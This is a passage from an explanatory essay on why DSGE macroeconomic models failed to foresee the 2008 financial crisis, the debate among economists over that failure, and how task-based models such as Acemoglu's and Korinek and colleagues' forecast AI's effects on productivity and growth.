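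A pool with drifting weights scored -258.5, barely better than the -260.4 of a pool with equal weights. The more traditional Bayesian model averaging scored -275.6. It assumes one of the models is true and shifts nearly all the weight to whichever seems to be ahead, so the forecaster gives up the protection of pooling in the years when it seems unnecessary. With drifting weights, the average weight on the model with frictions almost always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. It was about 0.4 in early 2008 and almost 0.8 a year later, but much of that rise came too late to be a warning.

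Del Negro and colleagues conclude that economists had some reason not to rely only on the model with frictions, but no reason to ignore it. This seems right about what forecasters should have done, but it is weaker as an explanation of what they did. The comparisons were made after the crisis, and they don't show that central banks had compared the two models beforehand and chosen the standard one for its forecasting record. Smith guessed, less flatteringly, that many macroeconomists were "probably content to use DSGE models for storytelling purposes" and didn't expect them to forecast well, though he admitted that he had not been in the field at the time.

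### Small shocks, calm data and old beliefs

Part of the standard model's advantage in calm years may come from how economists solve these models. A DSGE model of this size is hard to solve exactly, so economists replace each curve in it with a straight line that fits well near the economy's normal state. In the example of the firm that owes half the value of its machines, the straight line adds 0.2 points to the premium for each 1 percent fall in prices. That is close to the full calculation for a 5 percent fall (1 point versus 1.1) but far too low for a 40 percent fall (8 points versus 22). After a 50 percent fall, the firm has no net worth left, and nobody would lend to it at any premium.

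Del Negro and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A model with financial frictions, solved without linear approximation, might behave almost exactly like the standard model in calm years and very differently once borrowers reach their limits. Forecasters would then not have had to choose between the two models, and the apparent loss of accuracy in calm years from including finance would have come from the approximation. In 2013 it was still unknown whether such a model would forecast better.

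Another possible explanation is the data. One reader of Smith's post argued that the warnings from a model with frictions depend on the size of past financial shocks, and that these shocks may have looked small in US data from before 2008. Smith agreed that many economists probably thought this way, but said they were wrong because other countries had had financial crises and the US had had the Great Depression.

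The calm of the Great Moderation cannot fully explain why the models missed the crisis, though. It had made the New York Fed staff's forecast ranges too narrow, but Del Negro and Schorfheide found that the standard model's ranges for growth were too wide, probably because they had estimated it partly on the more volatile years before 1984. Even so, the fall in output of late 2008 lay far outside the model's likely range as of October 2007. A longer postwar sample would not have helped much, because the older US data contained plenty of volatility but no banking panic like those of the 1930s.

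Economists' beliefs about finance also contributed to the neglect of banks. In his June 2007 speech, Bernanke traced this neglect to the decades after the Second World War, when theorists concentrated on economies with complete markets, in which information is free and people can insure against any risk. Banks have little reason to exist in such an economy. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, without taxes, it makes no difference whether a firm finances itself with debt or shares. Economists who start from these ideas tend to treat finance as a reflection of the real economy. They assume that credit falls in a recession because firms have fewer good projects, so they see no need to model lenders.

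The evidence available in 2007 did not settle how much the financial accelerator mattered. Bernanke noted that firms with more cash tend to invest more, especially small firms with limited access to capital markets, as the accelerator predicts. But firms with a lot of cash may simply have better prospects, and if only the smallest firms pay a significant premium for outside funding, the accelerator might not matter much for the whole economy. However, he also cited Fed researchers who had found substantial premiums even in a sample that included large public companies, and a sharp rise in those premiums during the 2001 recession.

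Bernanke also said that a fall in home values could reduce spending by more than the usual wealth effect, because homeowners with less equity have to pay more to borrow. The damage would depend on how many households had little equity to begin with. He did not think anyone yet knew whether this effect was large enough to matter for the economy as a whole.

Bernanke was more confident about lenders. According to the theory of the bank-lending channel, trouble at banks reduces the supply of credit, as it had in the 1930s. Bernanke thought this was "unlikely to be quantitatively important" in the United States, because banks could raise money in deep capital markets and many borrowers could turn to other lenders. But he added that lenders who rely on uninsured funds pay more for them when their own finances weaken, that this probably applied to nonbank lenders too, and that the subject deserved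 more research.

The answer differs for borrowers and lenders. Economists had a usable model of how weak borrowers deepen a recession, but central banks didn't forecast with it. Economists also had history, theory and some evidence about the collapse of lenders, but the model that Del Negro and Schorfheide tested would not have captured such a collapse. Its banks never fail, because they pool their loans and charge a spread that covers the defaults.

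## What did economists conclude from the failure, and where do they disagree?

Economists mostly agree that the models central banks relied on had no lenders that could fail, but they disagree about what was at fault. Some blame the models' foundations, others blame economists' trust in the numbers or their choice of model, and a few say no one should expect a model to forecast a crisis. Each view implies a different test for economic models, including those that forecast AI's effects.

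### Why economists built the models this way

Much of the dispute is about microfoundations, the practice of deriving the behavior of a whole economy from the decisions of households and firms. Economists adopted it largely because of the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. He argued that a relationship estimated from past data may not hold after a policy changes, because it partly reflects what people expected under the old policy.

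Suppose inflation usually runs at 2 percent and people expect it to. In years when it unexpectedly reaches 4 percent, prices rise faster than wages, so firms hire more and unemployment falls from 5 to 4 percent. An economist who studies those years finds that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and may advise the government to hold inflation at 6 percent to bring unemployment down to 3. But once people expect 6 percent, wages rise by 6 percent too, so firms have no reason to hire more and unemployment goes back to 5. The estimate was accurate only when higher inflation was unexpected.

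Lucas proposed modeling the things that a new policy leaves unchanged, such as what people want and what firms can produce, and working out from these how behavior would respond. DSGE models grew out of this program. Stiglitz (2018), one of their harshest critics, agreed in *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong* that economists need microfoundations because a change in policy can alter relationships observed in the past, but he objected to the foundations they chose.

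### Were the foundations wrong?

The best-known critique is Krugman's (2009) *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?*, published in The New York Times Magazine a year after Lehman Brothers failed. Krugman argued that economists had mistaken "beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth". He thought their failure to predict the crisis mattered less than their failure to see that one was possible. Some macroeconomists, mostly at inland universities such as Chicago and Minnesota, saw recessions as an efficient response to changes in technology. Others, the New Keynesians, accepted that a lack of demand causes recessions but still assumed that people are perfectly rational and that financial markets get prices right.

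Krugman wrote that New Keynesians had to add a "fudge factor" to produce a slump like that of 2008, as he had done in his own work. This factor lowers private spending for no stated reason. The random term in the Smets-Wouters model is one example.

In July 2010, Robert Solow told a House subcommittee that DSGE models fail the "smell test" (Solow 2010). He said they treat the economy as if it were one person, at once worker, owner and consumer, who plans carefully and lives forever. This person has no conflicts of interest and nobody to deceive. If the economy is already doing its best for this person, the government can only make things worse, so the conclusion that policy to fight recessions is useless follows from the assumptions. Solow welcomed the sticky prices and other frictions that modelers had added, but he thought the basic story had not changed.

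Stiglitz asked of models that treat all households as one person, "Who is supposed to lend to whom?" In such a model, no household can owe money to another, and nobody can go bankrupt, so he concluded that the models had in effect ruled the crisis out. He also objected that in most DSGE models the shocks come from outside the economy, whereas markets created the housing bubble themselves. Before the crisis, economists recommended spreading mortgage risk as widely as possible, which Stiglitz compared to responding to the arrival of 100 people with Ebola in New York by sending two to each state. After the crisis, economists talked about contagion.

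Defenders of the models replied that the critics had their facts wrong. Chari (2010), an economist at the University of Minnesota, testified at the same hearing as Solow. He pointed out that Bernanke had spent his academic career putting financial frictions into DSGE models, that many central banks used a baseline model with sticky prices and wages, and that the standard model of the labor market was about unemployment. He added that economists who studied other countries had written a great deal about financial crises. Of about 440 papers at a conference that month, some 50 dealt with policy, and in none of those was doing nothing the government's best choice. A macroeconomist wrote in New Monetarism's *Solow in Grumpy Old Man Mode* (2010) that most serious research had moved beyond models with a single representative person and that Solow had not been paying attention.

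Both sides can be right, because they meant different things by "the models". Chari was defending a method, and the features he listed came from different economists' models. Solow was attacking the kind of model that dominated elite universities and many central banks. If one model includes unemployment and another includes financial crises, a central bank cannot use either to forecast what a crisis will do to unemployment.

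John Cochrane of the University of Chicago complained in *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (2009) that Krugman had dismissed all of the field's work since the mid-1960s as a waste of time. This is not quite fair, because Krugman had praised several lines of work from the 1980s and 1990s, including Bernanke's with Gertler and Kiyotaki's with Moore, and wanted to move them to the center of the field.

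Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, who build DSGE models, wrote the fullest defense of them. In *On DSGE Models* (2018), they accept that the models gave no sign of the growing danger. They blame the whole profession, which had not noticed the size and debts of the shadow banks, lenders without deposit insurance or a guaranteed right to borrow from the Fed. Their 2017 draft conceded less and opened less politely. It called people who dislike such models "dilettantes", a line that Noah Smith described as "pretty cringe-inducing" in Noahpinion's *The cackling cartoon villain defense of DSGE* (2017).

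Christiano and colleagues argue that modelers left out financial frictions because of the evidence they had. Earlier postwar recessions in the United States and Western Europe did not seem to come from finance. The stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 did little damage to output. When economists added either the financial accelerator or limits on borrowing tied to collateral, several studies found that the models responded to shocks much as before.

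This fits the forecasting record, in which the standard model did better in calm years, but the result depends on the test. Stiglitz quotes a 2017 critique by Anton Korinek, who now writes about the economics of AI. Korinek observed that economists usually judge DSGE models by how well they reproduce the typical size of fluctuations and the correlations among them. These statistics describe rare crises badly, so a good model of crises might do worse on the usual test than a model that leaves crises out. Stiglitz would give far more weight to errors in predicting deep downturns, since it hardly matters whether growth next year is 3.1 or 3.2 percent. Christiano and colleagues reply that Korinek's complaints amount to calling standard statistical methods unscientific. Their reply may answer his charge that economists have no proper measure of fit, but not his point about rare events.

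They have a better answer to Stiglitz's demand that a model explain how a moderate shock can do enormous damage. In 2015 Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki published a DSGE model of a run on shadow banks, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with round numbers. The banks hold assets worth 120 and owe 100 in short-term loans. If every lender refused to renew at once, the banks would have to sell their assets at low prices, but they would still raise more than 100, so no lender has a reason to run. Then house prices fall and the assets are worth 110. The banks are still solvent, but a forced sale would now raise only 95. Each lender who expects the others to leave now has a reason to leave too. A loss of 10 has therefore made a collapse possible. The example shows that economists can include a banking panic in a DSGE model, but this model was published seven years after the 2008 crisis.

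### Which results come from the data?

The growth economist Paul Romer thought that even the models' successes were suspect. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), he mocked the unexplained shocks in the Smets-Wouters model, calling the random shock to wages a "troll," the shock to prices a "gremlin," and the shock to investors' attitude to risk "aether." No person's decision causes these shocks, and modelers mostly assume that nobody can measure them directly.

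His more technical complaint is about identification, the problem of working out causes from data in which everything affects everything else. For example, an economist might have figures for wages and hours worked that vary by the same percentage and tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of -0.5. She wants to know how much less labor firms will hire if wages rise, and she assumes that whatever shifts the demand for labor is unrelated to whatever shifts the supply. If she also assumes that people work the same hours at any wage, she will estimate that a 1 percent rise in wages cuts the hours firms want by 2 percent. If she assumes instead that people offer 1 percent more hours for each 1 percent rise in wages, she will estimate a cut of only 1 percent. Both versions fit the data perfectly, so her estimate depends on what she assumes about workers.

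The difficulty grows with the number of variables. By Romer's simplified count, a system of seven variables, like that of Smets and Wouters, has 49 parameters but only seven equations to determine them, so economists must get the other 42 from another source. If people's expectations also matter, that number rises to 91. In practice, many of these values come from priors, the ranges of plausible values that economists choose before they look at the data. For example, the New York Fed economists centered their prior for the financial accelerator's strength on 0.05.

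Christiano and colleagues accept that macroeconomic data contain little information about some parameters, and see priors as a way to bring in other evidence. For example, if firms' records show that most prices change more often than every two years, an economist should penalize parameter values that imply otherwise. They also consider it good practice to compare the priors with the final estimates, so that readers can see what the data contributed.

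Romer's example shows how that comparison can mislead. If the economist fixes her assumption about workers tightly, her estimate for firms will be precise and differ from its starting value, which makes it look as though it came from the data. Changing the assumptions and checking whether the conclusion changes is more informative. Romer cites Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams, who did this with an earlier Smets-Wouters model and got different estimates.

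Another of Romer's examples is weaker. Around 1980 the Fed raised interest rates to about five points above inflation, and two recessions followed. Yet Smets and Wouters found that monetary policy shocks explained little of the movement in output, the kind of result Romer calls absurd. But these shocks are only the Fed's unexpected departures from its usual behavior, so its regular policy could still have a large effect on output.

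Romer blames the lack of protest on deference. He compares macroeconomists with string theorists in physics, who he thinks also follow revered leaders over evidence. He supports this mainly with anecdotes about his colleagues, and the claim is much less well supported than his argument about identification.

### Precision about an imaginary economy

Ricardo Caballero, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not blame the models for missing the crisis. In *Macroeconomics after the Crisis*, Caballero (2010) called severe crises almost by definition unpredictable, because they would do far less harm if people saw them coming. He worried that economists had begun to confuse their exact knowledge of the model's world with knowledge of the real one, which he called the "pretense of knowledge", a phrase borrowed from Friedrich Hayek.

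One of Caballero's examples is a parameter that measures how readily households postpone spending when interest rates rise. Economists estimate it from data on individuals, then use it to determine how much a whole economy saves. He asked what it had to do with the Chinese officials and Gulf rulers who were supplying much of the world's capital. The parameter may describe a household well, but as a description of national saving it is just another estimated relationship. By that reasoning, it is no safer from the Lucas critique than the relationships that microfoundations were supposed to replace.

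Caballero preferred the small models at the edge of the field, which isolate one mechanism, such as a bubble or a fire sale, and don't estimate its effect on the whole economy. He doubted that economists could simply add these mechanisms to a DSGE model one by one, because each addition makes the model economy more complicated, yet the people in it still have to understand all of it. In a model he built with Alp Simsek, banks normally need to know only whether their own trading partners are sound. When trouble starts, they also need to know about their partners' partners, and so on. If every bank has 20 partners, that is up to 400 banks two steps away and 8,000 three steps away, and at some point a bank gives up and stops lending.

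Christiano and colleagues object that policies act on many parts of an economy at once, and an official who relies on several small models has to add up the effects informally, where nobody can inspect the assumptions. This is a good argument for using a full model to compare policies. Caballero partly grants it, since he thinks informal commentators often pretend to even more knowledge than academics do. But it does not justify people's confidence in the numbers. The worst case in the Fed's June 2005 exercise gave peak unemployment to a tenth of a percentage point, and the figure was four points too low.

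### The right models existed, but economists relied on others

Bernanke, still chairman of the Fed, thought that economists' basic knowledge had held up fairly well. In *Implications of the Financial Crisis for Economics* (2010), he compared economics to the fight against AIDS, which needs scientists to find the cause, people to design drugs and treatment programs, and people to run those programs. He argued that the crisis was mostly a failure of the last two kinds of work, which he called economic engineering and economic management.

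Economists had understood bank runs since the 19th century, but they and the regulators had not noticed that shadow banks were now vulnerable to runs by money market funds and other short-term lenders, which had taken the place of depositors. In the four years before the crisis, US securities dealers' borrowing through repurchase agreements, which are very short-term loans, grew to two and a half times its earlier level. Once officials recognized the run, they followed advice that the journalist Walter Bagehot had published in 1873, to lend freely to solvent institutions against good collateral.

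Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, made a more general version of the argument in his 2015 book *Economics Rules*. He describes economics as a collection of models, each applicable in some circumstances, and thinks an economist's skill lies in judging which circumstances hold. Before 2008 economists had models of bubbles, runs and excessive risk-taking, but too many treated the efficient-markets model as the only one.

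Chari, too, told Congress that economists "had all the ingredients to see the problem". He gave three reasons they had not used those ingredients. Modelers had tried to match postwar US history, which contained no comparable crisis. Many had doubted that investors were shrewd enough to count on government bailouts, although Minnesota economists had warned since the late 1970s that such guarantees encourage banks to gamble. And the country spent too little on the research. The National Science Foundation's budget for economics was $27 million a year. Chari admitted that his point about funding might sound like special pleading.

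Bernanke was judging an institution that he led, and his defense of the science goes too far. Economists knew that runs happen, but they did not know how much damage a run on shadow banks would do. Bernanke himself had called for more research on weak lenders in June 2007. In 2010 he did acknowledge that economists needed to learn more about how people behave when they cannot put probabilities on what might happen.

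Rodrik's advice is hard to apply in advance, because the right model is much easier to recognize after the event. Caballero observes that people who claim to have foreseen a crisis never mention how many other crises they predicted that didn't happen. A rule for choosing among models has to work before anyone knows the outcome, as a prediction pool does by dividing weight among several models.

### Should anyone expect a model to forecast a crisis?

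Lucas argued in The Economist in 2009 that economists would never have a model that forecasts sudden falls in asset prices. If a reliable model showed that shares would fall by 20 percent next month, investors would sell today and prices would fall at once. Crashes can therefore surprise people only when the available information did not reveal them. He also defended the Fed's simulations with its FRB/US model, which he said showed what to expect if no crisis occurred and were never an assurance that none would.

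In 2003 Lucas declared that the "central problem of depression-prevention has been solved". Romer quotes his 2013 explanation, which was that monetary factors had not been a major source of instability in the postwar United States, not that they never could be.

Others lowered expectations for different reasons. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the next generation of DSGE models will predict the time and nature of the next crisis. Ricardo Reis, quoted in Conversable Economist's *What's Wrong with Macro?* (2018), estimates that public spending on predicting and preventing diseases is a hundred or even a thousand times as large as spending on predicting and preventing economic crises. Given how little is spent, he thinks economists' forecasts are perhaps not so bad.

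Critics answer that nobody expected economists to predict the date of the crisis. In the Belfer Center's *Why Did Economists Get it So Wrong?*, a macroeconomist writes that he and most of his colleagues had not seen even the danger of a severe recession, and had thought that the most liquid markets in New York and London could not break down. Stiglitz compares economists who say their models were never meant for such rare events to a doctor who tells a seriously ill patient that he only treats colds.

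Lucas's argument is convincing about the timing of a stock market crash. It is less convincing about houses, which are much harder to bet against than shares, so their prices can stay too high even when some investors can see that they are. It also doesn't address how much damage a crash will do, which the accelerator model could have helped to estimate in late 2008. Lucas's defense of the Fed's simulations is accurate, but a forecast that assumes no crisis is of little use to an official who wants to know how bad things could get.

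### When the past stops being a guide

In 2014 the econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon gave a reason why DSGE models fail in a crisis. People in these models form expectations by averaging over possible futures, using probabilities that describe how the economy has behaved so far. That average is the best available forecast only while those probabilities hold. If they shift, the forecasts are wrong on average, and more data from before the shift does not help.

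A made-up economy with two regimes shows why. Growth each year is halfway between last year's growth and a long-run average. That average is 2 percent for decades, then falls to -2 percent after a crisis. The forecaster keeps using the equation with the 2 percent average but feeds in each new growth figure. The table leaves out random shocks.

| Year after the shift | Forecast from old equation | Actual growth | Error | Error from repeating last year's growth |
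|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.0% | -2.0 points | -2.0 points |
| 2 | 1.0% | -1.0% | -2.0 points | -1.0 point |
| 3 | 0.5% | -1.5% | -2.0 points | -0.5 points |

Ordinary forecast errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out. Here the old equation is too optimistic by two points every year, because new data change its starting point but not the average built into it. A forecaster who uses no theory and assumes that this year will be like last year soon does better.

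The problem is worse inside a DSGE model, because its households use the same probabilities to plan. Their planning relies on the law of iterated expectations, under which today's best guess of next year's best guess is the same as today's best guess. That is true only if both guesses come from the same distribution. After an unexpected shift, the households keep planning for the old economy unless the modeler assumes that they discover the new average immediately. Hendry and Mizon's argument resembles the Lucas critique, but they direct it at the models that Lucas inspired.

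Modelers can partly account for shifts in the economy in two ways. They can include a shift in the model and give it a probability, as Gertler and Kiyotaki do for a run on banks. Christiano and colleagues admit that this makes people in the model implausibly well informed about something that happens two or three times a century. Modelers can also let people in the model learn about the economy as they go, and Chari points to work by Thomas Sargent that does this within otherwise conventional DSGE models. Neither approach, nor any other, solves the problem of a shift that nobody has imagined, though some methods recover faster.

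In 2008, Olivier Blanchard wrote that "the state of macro is good". By 2014, near the end of his time as the IMF's chief economist, he thought that the economy had "dark corners", such as a shortage of capital at banks or an interest rate already at zero, where a small shock can do great harm. Economists, in his view, had too easily assumed that small shocks push the economy only slightly off course before it returns to normal. The linear approximations they use to solve DSGE models are least accurate in the dark corners. Since nobody knows exactly where these corners begin, he advised governments to stay well away from them.

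Blanchard's 2018 review called for separate kinds of model and argued that economists should judge forecasting models by how well they forecast, even if the theory behind them is thin. That test alone would not have revealed the danger before 2008, because the model without banks scored better on it.

### What to check in a model

The diagnoses conflict more as explanations of 2008 than as advice, because a forecaster can run all the checks they imply on the same model. The last column of the table applies each check to the Fed's June 2005 exercise on falling house prices.

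| If the fault lay in | Check | In the June 2005 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The foundations | Can any setting of the model produce the outcome that people fear? | No, because no lender in the model could fail |
| Hidden assumptions | Which results change when the assumed numbers change, and what did the modeler add by hand? | Williams added the nervous consumers and the higher bond premium himself |
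| False precision | Does the range allow for the model being wrong? | The estimates went to a tenth of a point and came with no allowance for a financial crisis |
| The choice of model | Which published models contain the mechanism, and what do they predict? | The 1999 accelerator model was in print, but the exercise did not use it |
| Expecting too much of forecasts | What does the forecast assume will not happen? | A financial crisis |
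| A shift in the distribution | Will the conditions behind the estimates still hold? | The postwar US data contained no banking panic |

Most of these checks take a few days with the model or a search of the literature. The check for a shift is harder, and it conflicts with the usual way of testing a model. Chari told Congress that a useful model must match the main features of the historical data, and a forecaster who drops that requirement has little left to test a model against. He proposed adding data from other countries, which would have worked in 2005. But if AI can do most of the work that people do, a forecaster of its effects has no such data, because no country has been through that.

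## How do current models turn AI progress into economic forecasts?

Economists have no past episode to learn from, so most who forecast AI's effects work from the bottom up. They estimate how much AI reduces the cost of particular tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and add up the savings across the economy. The calculation needs only four inputs, but economists who use the same four have reached growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten because they disagree about the values.

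### Adding up the savings

A task-based model treats output as the product of many tasks, each done by workers or by machines, whichever is cheaper. Korinek and colleagues divide each task into instances, so that AI can review some contracts while lawyers review others. AI can lower the cost of an instance by helping a worker do it faster (augmentation) or by doing all of it (automation), which moves the work from labor to capital.

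Current models estimate how cheaper tasks affect the whole economy using a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, in an efficient economy a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the saving times that activity's share of output. If contract review accounts for 1 percent of output and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.1 percent. In such an economy the last hour of a lawyer's time is worth the same in every use, so a forecaster can value the time saved without knowing how it will be used.

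For AI the calculation becomes

$$\text{rise in TFP} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

where s is labor's share of output, m is the share of workers' tasks that AI affects (weighted by pay), d is the share of those tasks that people actually do with AI, and a is the cost saving each time, measured as a logarithm. Korinek and colleagues work through an example for the start of 2030, which gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent higher TFP.

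In the 100-dollar economy, workers earn $60, of which $18 is for tasks that AI affects. People use AI for $7.20 worth of that work. A logarithmic saving of 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36 percent, so the same work costs about $2.60 less. The formula gives $3.20 because it assumes that people do more of the work that has become cheaper, just enough to keep their spending on it constant. Korinek and colleagues think people have less room to switch between tasks, so they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. The exact solution of their model is 2.9 percent, between the two figures.

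### Three scenarios for 2030

These inputs are for the substantial scenario, which falls between the modest and extreme ones. The table lists the exact results for the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
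| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

US growth during the 1990s technology boom peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999, so even the substantial scenario would be unusual, and the extreme one has no precedent.

GDP rises by much more than TFP because automated work needs machines, and the economy builds more of them. Of the 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario, roughly 3 points come from TFP and more than 5 from a larger capital stock, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast the economy adds capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for its use. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would rise by 21 percent instead of 32. If investors supplied any amount of capital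 at an unchanged return, the rise would be 43 percent. Korinek and colleagues chose the fairly high figure of 3 percent because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which firms can finance in a world market and build in a year or two.

The scenarios draw on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggest that AI affected 14 percent of workers' tasks by mid-2026. The records cover only one of several AI assistants, and the estimate is conservative because it gives half weight to use that only assists a worker. About 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, according to the Census Bureau. Because these firms use it for only some of their work, Korinek and colleagues assume that people do 10 percent of the affected tasks with AI. The savings per task come from field trials and firms that adopted AI early.

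With these starting values, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far, which is too small to distinguish from noise in national statistics. We therefore can't yet tell from the data which scenario is under way, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The values for 2030 are assumptions that range from the low end to near the high end of what researchers think AI could do. Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on US adults' survey answers, and the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

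The scenarios also differ in how disruptive AI is. AI directly affects only cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62 percent of employment), and those who lose their jobs must search for new ones, often in occupations they don't know. AI does half of its work without a person in the modest scenario and 90 percent in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, the economy creates one new task for people for every two that AI takes over, as it did in the decades before 2017. In the extreme scenario, it creates none, which adds to unemployment and lowers labor's share of income. This assumption is a modeling choice, since no one has measured how many new tasks advanced AI will create.

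Korinek and colleagues list many omissions besides business cycles and finance. Prices in their model adjust at once, so laid-off workers who spend less can't cause further layoffs. The model assumes that robots do not improve, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030, and that machines get no better at the tasks they already did before 2024. A software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. The model does not distinguish computing equipment from other capital or explain why people save, and it leaves out politics, catastrophes and the value of AI that people use at home. Research responds to AI only slightly, and better research does not improve AI, which rules out self-reinforcing growth. The omissions don't all bias the results in one direction. Better robots or machines would raise output above the scenarios, while falling demand and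 lost skills would make the transition harder.

### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu set the pattern for these calculations with *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. An April 2024 draft had put the limit at 0.71 percent, which many others still quote.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind Acemoglu's forecast and 13 others. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that about 20 percent of US tasks are exposed to AI. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, so AI changes 4.6 percent of all tasks. In his forecast, AI saves 27 percent of labor costs on each of these tasks, and labor makes up 57 percent of their total cost.

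| Input | Acemoglu, ten years | Modest, to 2030 | Substantial, to 2030 | Extreme, to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 0.199 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of those done with AI | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Saving on each | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labor's share | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |

The modest scenario is nearly the same as Acemoglu's calculation, but with an earlier deadline. The substantial scenario gives 4.6 times his result, although none of its inputs is even twice as high as his. The share of tasks is 1.5 times as high, and the share done with AI and the saving on each are both about 1.7 times as high. Labor's share makes little difference. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a forecaster who is a little more optimistic about each of them will be much more optimistic about the total. The economists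 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reread the evidence for each of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his 0.07.

The 23 percent is probably the weakest of his inputs. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which found that the cost of building a system made most automation unprofitable. Firms can pay to use a language model by the word, so its costs are quite different.

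Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent, because the trials measured AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Computing a tax return has a clear right answer, but diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate depends on context, and it often takes a long time to tell whether the result was good, so AI has less to learn from.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), researchers who had run experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers repeated Acemoglu's calculation with much larger savings. They assumed that the time a task takes falls by 8 percent a year as AI models improve, which gave an average productivity gain of 175 percent. Multiplying that gain by 19.9 percent of tasks and a labor share of 57 percent gives about 20 percent over ten years, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

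But better AI accounts for only part of that difference. The researchers left out the 23 percent, as though firms would use AI on every task it can do. They also used a productivity gain in place of a cost saving. A worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time, and a cost saving cannot exceed 100 percent. Korinek and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, which makes the gain 1.01 instead of 1.75. Using that figure and restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent brings the total to about 2.6 percent. This is still almost four times his estimate, and seems a fairer measure of what improving models add to his calculation.

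### What the method assumes

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. As a task gets cheaper, people usually spend a smaller part of their income on it, so further savings matter less. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and work accounting for 10 percent of spending becomes completely free, total productivity rises by about 23 percent. It can't rise further from that work because the other tasks still cost as much as before. Hulten's formula has no such limit. For Acemoglu's small numbers the error is negligible, but in the extreme scenario the formula overstates the TFP gain by almost a fifth. The straight-line approximations in DSGE models had a similar flaw, but they understated the danger. Korinek and colleagues avoid this kind of error by solving their equations exactly.

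The theorem also assumes competitive markets, in which prices equal costs and people and machines move to wherever they are most useful. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a $100 contract review to $64. Competing law firms would lower their prices, and clients would order more reviews. A firm without competitors could keep charging $100 and take the $36 as profit, so clients would order no more reviews and the economy would gain less. The theorem also fails if displaced lawyers remain unemployed. Korinek and colleagues relax that part of the assumption but keep competitive markets.

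The most questionable assumption is that AI's abilities stay fixed. In Cunningham's comparison, many forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock, in which a given technology arrives, firms slowly adopt it, and productivity settles on a slightly higher path. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast relies on ratings of what AI could do in 2023 and on savings measured in early trials. IMF economists who applied his framework to Europe looked only five years ahead because they thought it could not capture longer-term transformation.

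Improvement in AI is therefore switched off in these forecasts, and an economist can easily restore it by letting the inputs rise over time, as Korinek and colleagues do. It is harder to choose how fast the inputs should rise. A forecaster who extrapolates recent progress has to guess when it will slow down. Holding AI's ability fixed is also a guess, though it looks more cautious, and progress since 2023 has made it hard to defend for a ten-year forecast.

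Acemoglu states in his abstract that the calculation holds as long as AI works through savings on individual tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. The criticism is fair to the extent that readers quote "no more than" as a limit on AI's total economic effect, because the limit applies only to savings on individual tasks and relies on inputs from one point in time.

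### Official bodies, banks and consultancies

Official bodies mostly adapt the same method. The IMF's economists forecast a productivity gain of about 1 percent for Europe over five years. The OECD, a research organization of mostly rich countries, adds links between industries, so cheaper legal work also lowers costs for the firms that buy it. But industries that AI barely improves take up a growing part of spending, which slows total productivity growth. The OECD's economists forecast 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year for the United States. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, which is true of about 42 percent of US jobs. It applies the same 23 percent as Acemoglu, lets savings rise from 25 to 40 percent over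 the coming decades, and forecasts a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. The forecast leaves out better products and new ones.

Goldman Sachs published a much higher forecast in 2023, of about 1.5 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year for ten years after widespread adoption. Its economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, excluded outdoor and physical jobs but still assumed that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's share of affected tasks. Like Acemoglu, they considered only part of what AI might eventually do, so the two forecasts differ more over how much firms will use AI than over whether it will become superhuman.

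### Simulations based on computing power

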